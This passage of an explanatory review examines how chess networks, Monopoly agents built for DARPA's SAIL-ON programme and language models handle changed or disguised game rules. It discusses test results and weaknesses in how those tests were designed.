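| More pieces of one kind than a player starts with | 97.2% | 30% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% | 31% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 23% |
| A lone black king against rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2% |

The network had never seen a board with 15 knights, yet it usually moved the pieces correctly. It must have learned something about how each piece moves that doesn't depend on the rest of the board looking familiar. But its choice of move on those boards was very poor, and may have been little better than chance.

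Agreement with Stockfish is a rough measure, especially at the start of a game, when many moves are about equally good. Puzzles avoid this problem because they have only one good move. On 1,000 puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, the network found Stockfish's move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. It made four illegal moves, each time moving a pinned piece, which exposed its own king to check.

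The researchers then had the network play full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games between each pair of players. For Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, they used Fairy-Stockfish.

| Game | Legal moves | Place among six | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 61% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 36% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 15% |

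The network's share of legal moves barely fell while its results fell a great deal, but even a small rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. If the errors were spread evenly and the network made 40 moves per game, it would make at least one illegal move in about 3% of standard chess games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games. The paper doesn't report what happened in the tournament after an illegal move. If an illegal move lost the game, some of the network's poor results in Horde came from breaking the rules rather than from weak strategy.

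In Horde the network won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table and the 15% score show that 76 is the total.) Black has a new goal in Horde, to capture every pawn, and Mészáros and colleagues take the better results as Black as a sign that the network had learned that capturing is useful. But capturing is useful in standard chess too, so a habit learned there also serves the new goal. Black was also the easier side, winning 61% of the games when the versions of Fairy-Stockfish played each other. The network's extra wins as Black are therefore weak evidence that it adapted.

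### Did the network get worse at Chess960?

The two studies seem to disagree about Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network, which has 9 million weights, and its rating collapsed. The larger network that Mészáros and colleagues trained had almost the same Lichess rating in Chess960 as in standard chess, although it did much worse against Stockfish in Chess960.

| Network and test | Opponents | Standard chess | Chess960 |
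|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million weights, Lichess | almost all bots | 2054 | 1539 |
| 270 million weights, tournament | weakened Stockfish | 105 above their average | 132 below their average |
| 270 million weights, Lichess | people and bots | 1550 | 1571 |

The network lost about 515 and 237 points in the first two rows, where nearly all its opponents were programs. Only the last row shows no loss, but there the mix of opponents changed along with the game. The network played people in 14% of its standard chess games (here bullet, a very fast form) and 57% of its Chess960 games.

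That matters because such networks do much better against people than against bots. The largest network from 2024 was rated 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans, with the same weights and rules. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People tend to resign when losing badly, whereas bots play on, which gives the network more chances to make a mistake. Bots may also exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. And since the two groups rarely play each other, their ratings may not be on the same scale. Whatever the reason, a shift from 14% to 57% human games could raise a rating enough to hide a real decline.

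The ratings also come from different pools of players, since Lichess rates Chess960 separately, and a rating only compares a player with others in the same pool. The network's rating of 1550 in bullet put it ahead of 48.5% of players, while its slightly higher 1571 in Chess960 put it ahead of only 42.9%.

Even the rating of 1571 is hard to interpret. The network scored 30% in Chess960 against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which would suggest a rating of about 1890 if they had all been rated 2041. The opponents must have varied widely in strength, or the rating hadn't settled after 100 games.

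Mészáros and colleagues suggest another explanation. Stockfish searches for a move in the same way in both games, but people rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, which they lose when the pieces are shuffled. If the network and its human opponents all get worse by a similar amount, their ratings stay the same. The part about Stockfish fits a result in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), where the standard arrangement is not unusual for an engine that searches. Stockfish evaluated all 960 starting positions and put White ahead by 0.33 pawns on average, close to the 0.28 pawns for the standard one.

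The claim about people is plausible but untested, since nobody measured how much worse these opponents played in Chess960 than in standard chess. The change in opponents alone could explain the steady rating.

The opening can't be the network's only problem in Chess960. In the Chess960 tournament, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides before the network took over, and the network still did much worse than in standard chess. Positions that arise from a shuffled start evidently stay unfamiliar for some time. The Lichess ratings can't show whether people's play got worse by as much.

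### Rules that stayed the same

The pieces move the same way in all three games, apart from details such as castling. A high rate of legal moves therefore shows that the network still follows the old rules on new boards, which would be a fault if those rules changed.

In Chess960, the network opened by moving a pawn two squares in 829 of the 959 shuffled starting positions, so 86% of its first moves would be illegal under DeepMind's one-square pawn rule. It also opened largely by habit, pushing the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 695 of the positions, regardless of how the pieces behind them were arranged. Stockfish did so in only 267.

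The network also has no input for the rules. KataGo receives the rules as a list of numbers, but this network's 77-character input describes only the position. In Horde, the input at least differs from standard chess because it shows a board with 36 pawns. If stalemate became a win, each position would produce the same input as before, so the network would make the same moves.

The threefold repetition rule in standard chess already causes this problem. It lets a player claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position as input, so it can't detect repetitions. The network drew 41% of its bullet games on Lichess.

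Neither study trained its network further on a variant, so the effort needed to adapt one is unknown. Imitation also requires a teacher that already plays the changed game well, so someone would first have to adapt an engine and then have it choose moves for a new set of positions. Labelling the original data, including the separate estimates for each legal move, took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of Stockfish running without parallel processing.

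### Remembering positions or working them out

Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, trained on half a billion positions, solved 95.4% of their 10,000 test puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in the training data, so the network could not have solved most of them by recalling exact positions. It is hard to tell whether the network works a position out or recalls similar ones.

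Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, studied this with general-purpose language models not trained specifically for chess. They prepared three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred in at least 1,000 games between strong players. The second set came from ten random legal moves by each side, and the third from placing pieces on the board at random. Standard chess rules applied throughout. The table shows how often the OpenAI models chose a legal move.

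| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers also ran with as little reasoning as possible, showed the same pattern. Their rates of illegal moves rose from 2.2% and 0.2% on familiar positions to 72.0% and 51.6% on random ones. (Claude's figure is partly a matter of format, since 40% of its answers on random positions ran into a length limit.)

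Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. But legal moves are also harder to find in the random positions. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions, and check rules out most moves. Depending on the model, positions with check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in the random set. Unfamiliarity still seems to matter, since even in positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the second set to 51.7% in the third. Mészáros and colleagues' network did better on its boards full of knights, but it was never in check on them, so the results aren't comparable.

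Move quality fell too. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 0.09 pawns per move on familiar positions, 0.70 after random moves and 2.87 on random placements. Each illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns. People might also play worse on such boards, but the study includes no human players for comparison.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model remembers, because each extra word of reasoning brings a smaller percentage improvement on unfamiliar boards. That is a harsh reading of their own results, because with more reasoning, GPT-5's rate of illegal moves on random boards fell from 65% to about 12%, a larger drop than on either of the other sets.

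Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, studied language models trained on chess. He built a much smaller network, KinGPT, with 25 million weights, and trained three versions of it to copy the best move in different sets of positions. He then tested all three on 300 puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves, alongside ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights that other researchers had trained on chess games, puzzles and websites.

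| Model | Training positions | Best move | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT | 13.3 million from puzzles | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT | 54,681 from Stockfish's games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT | both sets | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT | games, puzzles and web text | 27.9% | 83.7% |

Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained models, since a tiny network that can only solve puzzles beats a much larger one. His results show that a good puzzle score doesn't prove a general grasp of chess, but they don't show that ChessGPT was only matching patterns. The second row is also weaker evidence than it seems, because that version learned from about 244 times fewer positions than the first, and from a different kind of position.

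Small changes in wording also affected some general-purpose models. Telling them how soon checkmate was possible raised OpenLLaMA's share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% but lowered RedPajama's from 19.3% to 3.1%.

Tang then paired the models with a program that rejected bad moves, listed the legal ones and let the model try again, up to ten times. RedPajama produced a legal move in 95.3% of positions, compared with 50.8% when it had ten attempts without this help. Ordinary code now handled the rules, as in AlphaZero, and supplied the legal moves, so the improvement is little evidence of what the model had learned about chess.

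## Monopoly with rules changed during a tournament

The chess networks' weights stayed fixed during every test, so they could not learn from a variant while playing it. A person who notices a change can adjust mid-game. DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced SAIL-ON, a research programme to build software that can do this too.

### Separate teams for the games and the players

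The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines "novelty" as any situation that violates a stated or unstated assumption about the world in which a program acts. This includes unannounced rule changes and new behaviour by opponents under the same rules. DARPA wanted ways to describe and measure novelties, programs that respond well to them, and tests in several settings, including a military one. It planned 42 months of work from October 2019. USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) gives November 2019 as the actual start and 2023 as the planned end.

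DARPA complained that researchers in this field often tested their systems on changes they had made themselves. SAIL-ON therefore had some teams build and change the games and others build the players, called agents. One of DARPA's examples was a poker game in which sevens suddenly become wild. The evaluators would count the hands played since the change and record whether the agent had noticed it and how well it was responding.

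### A tournament in GNOME

A team from the University of Southern California (USC) and Purdue University received $1.2 million and chose Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the team's simulator, GNOME, which the team demonstrated in 2020. In Monopoly, players roll dice to move around a board of 40 squares, buy properties and charge each other rent. A player who owns every property of one colour can build houses there and charge much more. The last player who isn't bankrupt wins.

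A test in GNOME is a series of games, called a tournament:

1. The evaluators enter an agent against three hand-written players that never adapt.
2. The agent plays some games under the standard rules. Its builders don't know how many.
3. From then on, the simulator applies the same change at the start of every game. In one example, a tournament has 40 games and the change arrives in game 10.
4. The agent sends a signal when it is confident that something has changed. It has to keep playing and can't go away to retrain.
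5. The evaluators compare the share of games it won before and after the change, and repeat the tournament several times because dice make single results unreliable.

The simulator gives the agent the state of the board and the other players' visible actions as data. The builders know that a change is coming, but not what it will be or when.

### A tax for passing Go

In The Conversation, one of GNOME's developers described a "wealth tax" that makes players pay each time they pass the starting square, Go, instead of collecting the usual $200.

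Suppose the tax is also $200, and an agent buys any property it lands on if it will have at least $100 left. It has $450 and lands on Pacific Avenue, which costs $300 and is nine squares before Go. It buys the property and has $150 left. If nothing else happens before it passes Go, it will owe $200 and be $50 short, whereas under the normal rules it would have $350.

Many players would mortgage a property at this point. GNOME's simplest player declares bankruptcy whenever it runs out of cash, so this purchase would end its game. The loss comes a turn or two after the mistaken purchase, which makes the cause harder to find for an agent that learns only from results. A person who knew about the tax could keep more cash when approaching Go.

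Other changes affect which properties are worth owning. A player on Park Place normally has a 1 in 36 chance of reaching Boardwalk, two squares ahead, on the next roll. With three dice, the lowest possible roll is three, so the chance is zero. In another version, Boardwalk and Park Place keep their colour and all the other coloured properties turn green, so it is almost impossible to own all the green ones. If different players own Boardwalk and Park Place, neither will sell, and everyone keeps collecting $200 a lap. Kejriwal and Thomas found that most of these games never ended. All the moves were legal, but the agents in the demonstration, including one partly trained by reinforcement learning, had no strategy for breaking the deadlock.

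### Scoring detection and recovery

An agent detects a change correctly if it signals at least once after the change and never before it. The detection score is the percentage of tournaments in which it does so, and the evaluators report false alarms separately. For quality of play, SAIL-ON uses

reaction performance = *W*(agent) / *W*(baseline)

where *W*(agent) is the agent's win rate after the change and *W*(baseline) is a reference player's win rate before it. If the reference player won 65% of its games and the agent wins 78%, its reaction performance is 120%.

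This number doesn't show how much the change hurt the agent, which might have won 98% of its games before. Measuring the harm requires comparing the agent's win rates before and after the change. GNOME also records the win rate towards the end of the tournament, which shows how far the agent recovers.

### The outside evaluations

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent entered in the tournament. The agent looks only one step ahead and evaluates the resulting position by adding the value of its properties, the rents it expects in the short and long term, and the benefit of completing a colour group. To estimate that benefit, it forecasts its cash after five laps of the board, including the five payments it would collect at Go.

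The evaluation function takes game quantities like these as inputs. If the simulator returns a payment of −$200, the forecast immediately falls by $2,000, without any learning. The counter-game program had the same advantage when the maximum take was a parameter.

Independent evaluators then ran tournaments of 100 games with hidden changes. Class changes add new kinds of objects or actions, attribute changes alter values such as rents, and representation changes rearrange the board or the colour groups.

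| Change | Detected | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
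| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

How often the agent detected a change had little to do with how well it played afterward. It missed most of the medium and hard representation changes, yet won slightly more often than before. It detected nearly half of the hard class changes but won only 29% of its games, when four equal players would each win 25%. The agent's evaluation function probably had no input for a new kind of object, but this is a guess because the evaluators kept the changes secret.

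Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, report a later evaluation with more than 60 hidden changes and at least 600 tournaments. They illustrate the types of change with a right to stay in jail, loans between players, and a duty to build evenly on all properties of a colour. Their agent raised no false alarms. It detected every change in eight of the nine categories and 80% of those in the ninth.

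The misses came from changes that take effect only in rare situations. If the rule that houses must be built evenly applies only to the green properties, an agent that never owns all of them will never encounter it.

When reaction performance is converted back to win rates, the agent won 79% to 98% of its games before the changes and 74% to 99% after them. Its win rate rose in four categories and fell in five, by at most seven percentage points. Thai and colleagues conclude that their agent handles such changes perfectly. But the game before each change was always standard Monopoly, so the spread in the "before" figures must come from something else, such as luck in a small number of games. A rise or fall of a few points is therefore weak evidence of how the changes affected the agent.

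The researchers made a more informative comparison by running the agent with and without its system for handling changes. The system raised the agent's win rate from 76% to 83% for changed actions, from 68% to 82% for changed relations between properties, and from 73% to 90% for changed interactions. But the agent still won most of its games without the system, so many of these changes did far less harm than the changed mazes and missing enemies did to the Atari programs.

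### What makes a change large?

SAIL-ON's teams also tried to sort changes by type, but their lists differed slightly. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. *NovPhy* (2023) has "environments" in place of "rules". DARPA had warned from the start that its first version of the list might have the levels in the wrong order.

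*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) separates the world, what an agent observes of it, and the agent's internal state. A new rule that players must build evenly changes the world, but no agent observes the change until someone triggers the rule. The framework also raises the question of whether a visible change should count as a novelty if it doesn't affect an agent's performance. For example, if Boardwalk and Park Place both turn lime green, a player who can recognise the new colour needs no new strategy.

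Other researchers have proposed measuring how much the new situation differs from the old one. This could help an agent detect changes, but it wouldn't necessarily predict how much they hurt its performance, as the counter game showed. The difficulty labels in the 2021 evaluation didn't predict this either. The agent won 75% of its games after easy representation changes and 82% after hard ones.

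### Repairing a model of the rules

An agent that keeps an explicit list of the rules can use a failed prediction to find out which rule has changed. Thai and colleagues give the example of a player with $500 who pays a $50 fine to leave jail. The agent predicts a balance of $450 but observes $477. It then treats the fine as unknown, tries every value from $1 to $500, and finds that only a $23 fine would leave $477. The agent writes the new fine into its rules and plans with it from then on.

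One observation is enough here because a programmer had already marked the fine as a value that might change. (In the outside evaluation, the team used ordinary Python code for detection because this method was too slow. The high detection scores therefore don't test it directly.)

Peng and colleagues, whose Monopoly results appeared earlier, designed an agent that learns the rules themselves. Each rule consists of conditions, an action and a result. For example, if a player is on Baltic Avenue and rolls a five, the player's new location is Vermont Avenue. The agent uses and repairs its rules in four steps:

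1. It predicts the next state of the game from the current state and action.
2. It measures the error as √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …), where each *d* is the difference between prediction and observation in one feature. A wrong owner counts as 1, for instance.
3. If the error is too large, it searches through slightly altered sets of rules. It can add a condition to a rule, remove conditions, or add a new rule. It stops when a set predicts the observed state closely enough, or keeps the best set it has found.
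4. Between moves, it practises in imagined games that follow the repaired rules, and adjusts its policy.

The researchers set the acceptable error limit at 4. Fifteen features could each be wrong by 1 without exceeding it, since √15 is about 3.9, so a small rule change might not trigger a repair. When the agent learned from 200 turns of a game, its predictions soon became much better than a random baseline, but never consistently perfect.

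In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, the agent that recovered faster than an ordinary learner used only its graph of facts about the game, without the repaired rules or imagined games. The result supports giving a learner explicit facts, but the researchers didn't test whether repaired rules speed up recovery.

Balloch's thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), introduces WorldCloner, which learns symbolic rules, repairs them, and practises in imagined games. He compared it with PPO (the method from the Atari studies) and DreamerV2, which also practises in imagined games but uses a neural network to predict what happens. The agents had to cross small grid worlds to reach a goal.

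| Change | WorldCloner | DreamerV2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | second to adapt | first to adapt | last to adapt |
| Lava becomes safe, opening a shortcut | adapted faster than PPO | never found the shortcut | adapted more slowly |
| Lava becomes harmful | joint first | joint first | never regained full performance |

WorldCloner beat PPO in all three cases, but DreamerV2 matched or beat WorldCloner in two of them. Much of WorldCloner's advantage over PPO may therefore come from practising in a model of any kind rather than from having symbolic rules. The thesis's summary figures are also averages of only three runs.

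The safe lava is hard for any learner, because an agent that has learned to avoid lava has no reason to test it again. Balloch also compared methods that make agents try unfamiliar actions. Agents using some of these methods found the shortcut, while others never did. It is also hard to decide how much evidence an agent needs before it believes that a rule has changed, especially when the change is a slightly biased die.

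Balloch measured speed of recovery in these comparisons by counting the steps from the change until performance settled. He included only runs that settled both before and after the change, so a method that usually failed but occasionally recovered quickly could score well. A second measure adds the final reward before the change to the total reward collected while adapting, and includes runs that never recovered.

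### Players that never adapt

If a player's strategy is fixed, researchers can measure only how much a change alters its results. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested 30 fixed strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under 20 changes and ten poker strategies under five changes.

Let *A*₀(*i*, *m*) be player *i*'s score against player *m* in the original game, and *A*ⱼ(*i*, *m*) its score after change *j*. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the two opponents' scores add up to 1. With *n* players, the study defines

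robustness of player *i* under change *j* = Σ *A*ⱼ(*i*, *m*) / (*n* − 1)

impact of change *j* = Σ |*A*ⱼ(*i*, *m*) − *A*₀(*i*, *m*)| / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

The first sum covers all of player *i*'s opponents, and the second covers every ordered pair of players.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the study's original version, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 did not change the scores. Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, scored about the same under most changes, whereas the scores of players that always cooperated or always defected ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65.

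In one changed version, players get 60 points each if they make the same choice and 20,000 each if they choose differently. Players were scored only against each other, so everyone scored 0.5, and Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that the choice no longer matters. It no longer affects who gets more points, but it would matter a great deal to players trying to collect as many as possible.

In poker, the score was a player's share of the cash. Swapping the players' hands before the showdown had the largest impact, about 0.09, while changing the ranking of hands had much less. Several of these strategies call or raise regardless of how good their hand is, so a new ranking causes them few mistakes.

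A player that acted at random had the highest average robustness. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that rule changes can't easily disrupt a strategy with no pattern. But their formula measures the score after a change rather than the loss caused by it, and the random player was already doing well before the rules changed. In ordinary poker, it took 76% of the cash from one of the most elaborate strategies. Its high robustness may be mostly due to weak opponents.

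### Hiding the changes

Researchers who both build an agent and choose the changes can easily end up testing it on what they designed it to notice. SAIL-ON therefore separated the two jobs and withheld from the agents' developers the 45 to 50 changes that GNOME's evaluators used. Peng and colleagues weren't even told which changes their system had missed, so they couldn't tune it to find them.

Secrecy prevents a team from writing code for a particular change, but not from preparing for the likely types. The agents' builders had a public version of GNOME with a sample generator, and the evaluators occasionally released some of the changes they had used. The builders could also guess from Monopoly itself that prices, rents, colours or dice might change. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had built their agent to track such values, and it detected 75% to 90% of attribute changes but fewer than half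 of class changes, which they had not anticipated as well.

The test also left out some difficulties that an agent would meet elsewhere. The agent's builders knew that every tournament contained a change. The evaluators checked beforehand that the agent wouldn't crash. They also asked teams not to exploit technical clues in the simulator's data, and trusted them to comply. False alarms could only occur before the change. If the change came in the fifth game, an example Thai and colleagues give, the agent had to avoid false alarms for only four games, which is much easier than avoiding them over months of normal play.

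Even when the rule changes are kept secret, the evaluators' choice of changes can favour some agents. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) describes a way to create rule changes for GNOME and rate them by how much they alter one reinforcement-learning agent's results. This removes changes that have no effect, but it favours those that affect that type of agent. The Atari researchers had a similar problem when they picked variations on which most programs had already done worse. A fairer sample would include changes the evaluators chose before seeing any agent play.

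## Language models told that a familiar rule has changed

The Monopoly agents had to discover each change for themselves, but anyone can tell a language model the new rule by typing it into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. This is more flexible than any method described so far. KataGo accepts only the settings on its list, and CadiaPlayer needs a complete logical description, but a prompt can hold any rule that a person can put into words.

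Telling a language model that a rule has changed doesn't change its weights, which it learned largely from text about the usual game. Nearly everything written about chess assumes that a bishop starts on f1, so one sentence in the prompt about a different setup has to outweigh all of that text.

### Knights and bishops trade places

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this on four models: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. In the chess task, one of 11, the models had to judge whether an opening of four moves, two by each side, was legal. They did this for ordinary chess and for a board on which the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, which is one of the 960 arrangements in Chess960.

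One of the paper's examples is 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5, where B stands for a bishop and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. In ordinary chess, all four moves are legal. Each side's pawn move clears a diagonal for its bishop, which lets White's bishop go from f1 to e2 and Black's from f8 to c5.

On the swapped board, White's bishops start on b1 and g1. Neither can reach e2 because White's own pawns still block their only exits, a2, c2, f2 and h2, so the opening is illegal. The opening 1. e4 e6 2. Ng3 Nd6 (N is a knight) is legal on the swapped board, where White's knight moves from f1 to g3 and Black's from c8 to d6. In ordinary chess it is illegal, because no knight can reach either square that early.

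The researchers used a program to generate 400 openings. Half were legal only in ordinary chess and half only on the swapped board, so guessing scores 50% under either set of rules. The table shows the results for prompts that asked the models to think step by step.

| Model | Ordinary board | Swapped board | Located the pieces on the swapped board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
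| GPT-3.5 | 60.2% | 48.9% | 93.3% |
| Claude 1.3 | 60.2% | 50.4% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | 48.5% | 51.2% | 23.3% |

The last column is a control. A model could fail simply because it had missed or misread the sentence about the new setup. The researchers therefore gave the models the same sentence and asked where the knights and bishops start, 15 times for each of the eight pieces. GPT-4 was always right. It had taken in the change, and it still judged the openings about as well as a coin. (With 400 openings, pure guessing lands within five points of 50% about 95% of the time.)

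Only GPT-4's drop is informative, because the other three models were already close to guessing on the ordinary board and their scores could not fall much further. PaLM 2 also mostly failed the control.

Wu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting to the usual version of a task. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop, but GPT-4 didn't simply apply the ordinary rules every time. Each opening is legal on exactly one of the two boards, so a model that ignored the change would get wrong every opening it had judged correctly in ordinary chess, and would score about 12%. GPT-4 may have used the new board for some openings and the old one for others, or it may have guessed throughout. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because every wrong answer about the swapped board is also the right answer for ordinary chess. Testing openings that are legal on both boards,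 or on neither, would have helped, because a model that slipped back to ordinary chess would usually judge them correctly, while a guessing model would get half of them wrong.

The paper prints one sample question for the swapped board, and its opening, 1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5, is illegal in both setups because a knight can't move from f1 to the neighbouring square e2. This may be only a mistake in the example. But if the test itself included such openings with the wrong answers recorded, GPT-4's score would understate its ability.

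The same study changed a rule of the card game SET. A player normally looks for three cards on which each of four attributes (colour, shape, shading and number) is either the same on all three or different on all three. Under the changed rule, exactly two of the three cards must have the same number. The models were given a board of 12 cards and two cards of a set, and had to find the third. GPT-4's success rate fell from 100% to 61%, although it could tell valid sets from invalid ones under the new rule 96% of the time. Some of this drop may be because the new task is harder. Two cards determine the third under the usual rule, but under the new rule either of two cards would complete the set, and the model has to find out which of them is on the board.

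Under changed rules, thinking step by step helped GPT-4 much more in SET than in chess. It raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 61% in the changed version of SET. In chess, it added 14 points on the ordinary board but fewer than four on the swapped one. Worked examples can help too. In another of the 11 tasks, adding two-digit numbers in base 9, GPT-4 improved from 39% to 88% after seeing 16 examples. Wu and colleagues report results with worked examples only for arithmetic.

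All four models date from before companies trained language models to reason at length before answering, so GPT-4's 53.6% is a poor guide to how a current model would handle the swapped board.

### Disguises and rule changes

Suppose someone swaps the names "knight" and "bishop" in the rules of chess, both in the setup and in the description of how the pieces move. The new rules look strange, but they describe ordinary chess in disguise, because every position, legal move and result matches one in the usual game once the names are swapped back.

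In the swapped-pieces experiment, the pieces keep their names and moves but start on different squares. Renaming them can't turn the game back into ordinary chess, because the piece on f1 would still jump like a knight even if a player called it a bishop. So this is a rule change, even though the game looks much more like ordinary chess than the renamed version does.

Researchers use both disguises and rule changes to find out whether a model reasons or remembers. Remembering the familiar game can help a model that sees through a disguise, but it may mislead one that recognises ordinary chess in the swapped version. Good play under a disguise is therefore weak evidence that a model could cope with a rule change. Wu and colleagues raise a version of this problem about their own tasks, some of which a model could solve by translating them back into the familiar form.

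*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, which reported the Nim results near the start, also covers four disguises of tic-tac-toe. The mildest replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the game's name. In another, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. A square of numbers shows why this is tic-tac-toe:

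```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three of these numbers does. Claiming a number is the same as marking its square. A player who holds 2 and 5 threatens to claim 8, which would complete a diagonal. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total becomes 30. The last disguise is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

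Six small and mid-sized models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows how often they chose one of the best moves in positions where the choice mattered.

| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Numbers that add up to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
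| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Two models got worse and three got slightly better, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap for all models except GPT-OSS. The river story hurt a different pair, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen, and none of the disguises hurt every model.

In the summaries of its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of cases when the game had a total of 15. With a total of 30, it did so in only 26% of cases but still played almost perfectly. It may have recognised the game more often without naming it. But this model, at least, probably didn't need to remember tic-tac-toe to play well, because otherwise it should have made many more mistakes when it didn't name the game.

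Unlike most games, however, tic-tac-toe is small enough to work out on the spot. In undisguised Connect Four, the much stronger models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games against Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000 simulations, even though they presumably had plenty of text about the game to draw on. They lasted about ten moves on average. A model can therefore be robust to a change in how a game looks and still play the game badly.

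### Rules in nonsense words

The Game Description Language lets researchers disguise many games at once. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave descriptions of 35 games to four language models. They asked the models to do what CadiaPlayer's rule-reading code does, such as list the legal moves in a position or write out the position that follows a move, rather than to win. A conventional program can check these answers exactly.

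To disguise a game, the researchers replaced every name that isn't a keyword of the language. With dictionary words, the rule for legal moves in the counter game might look like this:

```
(<= (legal ?player (chair ?k))
    (true (forest ?player))
    (true (lamp ?n))
    (river ?k)
    (bread ?n ?k ?rest))
```

Here "chair" stands for taking counters, "lamp" for the pile and "bread" for subtraction. CadiaPlayer would play this version exactly as well as the original, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. Two other versions replaced the names, one with numbered placeholders (term1, term2 and so on) and the other with random strings of letters and digits.

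The table shows how often each model wrote out exactly the right position after five moves from the start.

| Names in the description | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

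Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-OSS, which lost nearly four-fifths of its score under the gentlest disguise and almost all of it under the harshest. The decline also grows with the length of the task. With placeholders instead of the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 9 points lower after one move and 18 points lower after ten.

The exact score is strict, so the study also measures overlap, which is the number of facts in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number in either. If the correct position has ten facts and the model writes ten, nine of them right, the overlap is 9/11, or 82%, while the exact score is zero. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with random strings (89.8%) than with the original names (86.5%). It evidently didn't need meaningful names to follow the rules, even if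 they helped it avoid small slips.

Dictionary words gave the lowest exact scores for all four models. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the words' own meanings interfere. If so, this disguise partly resembles a rule change, because what the model remembers about the words conflicts with the description.

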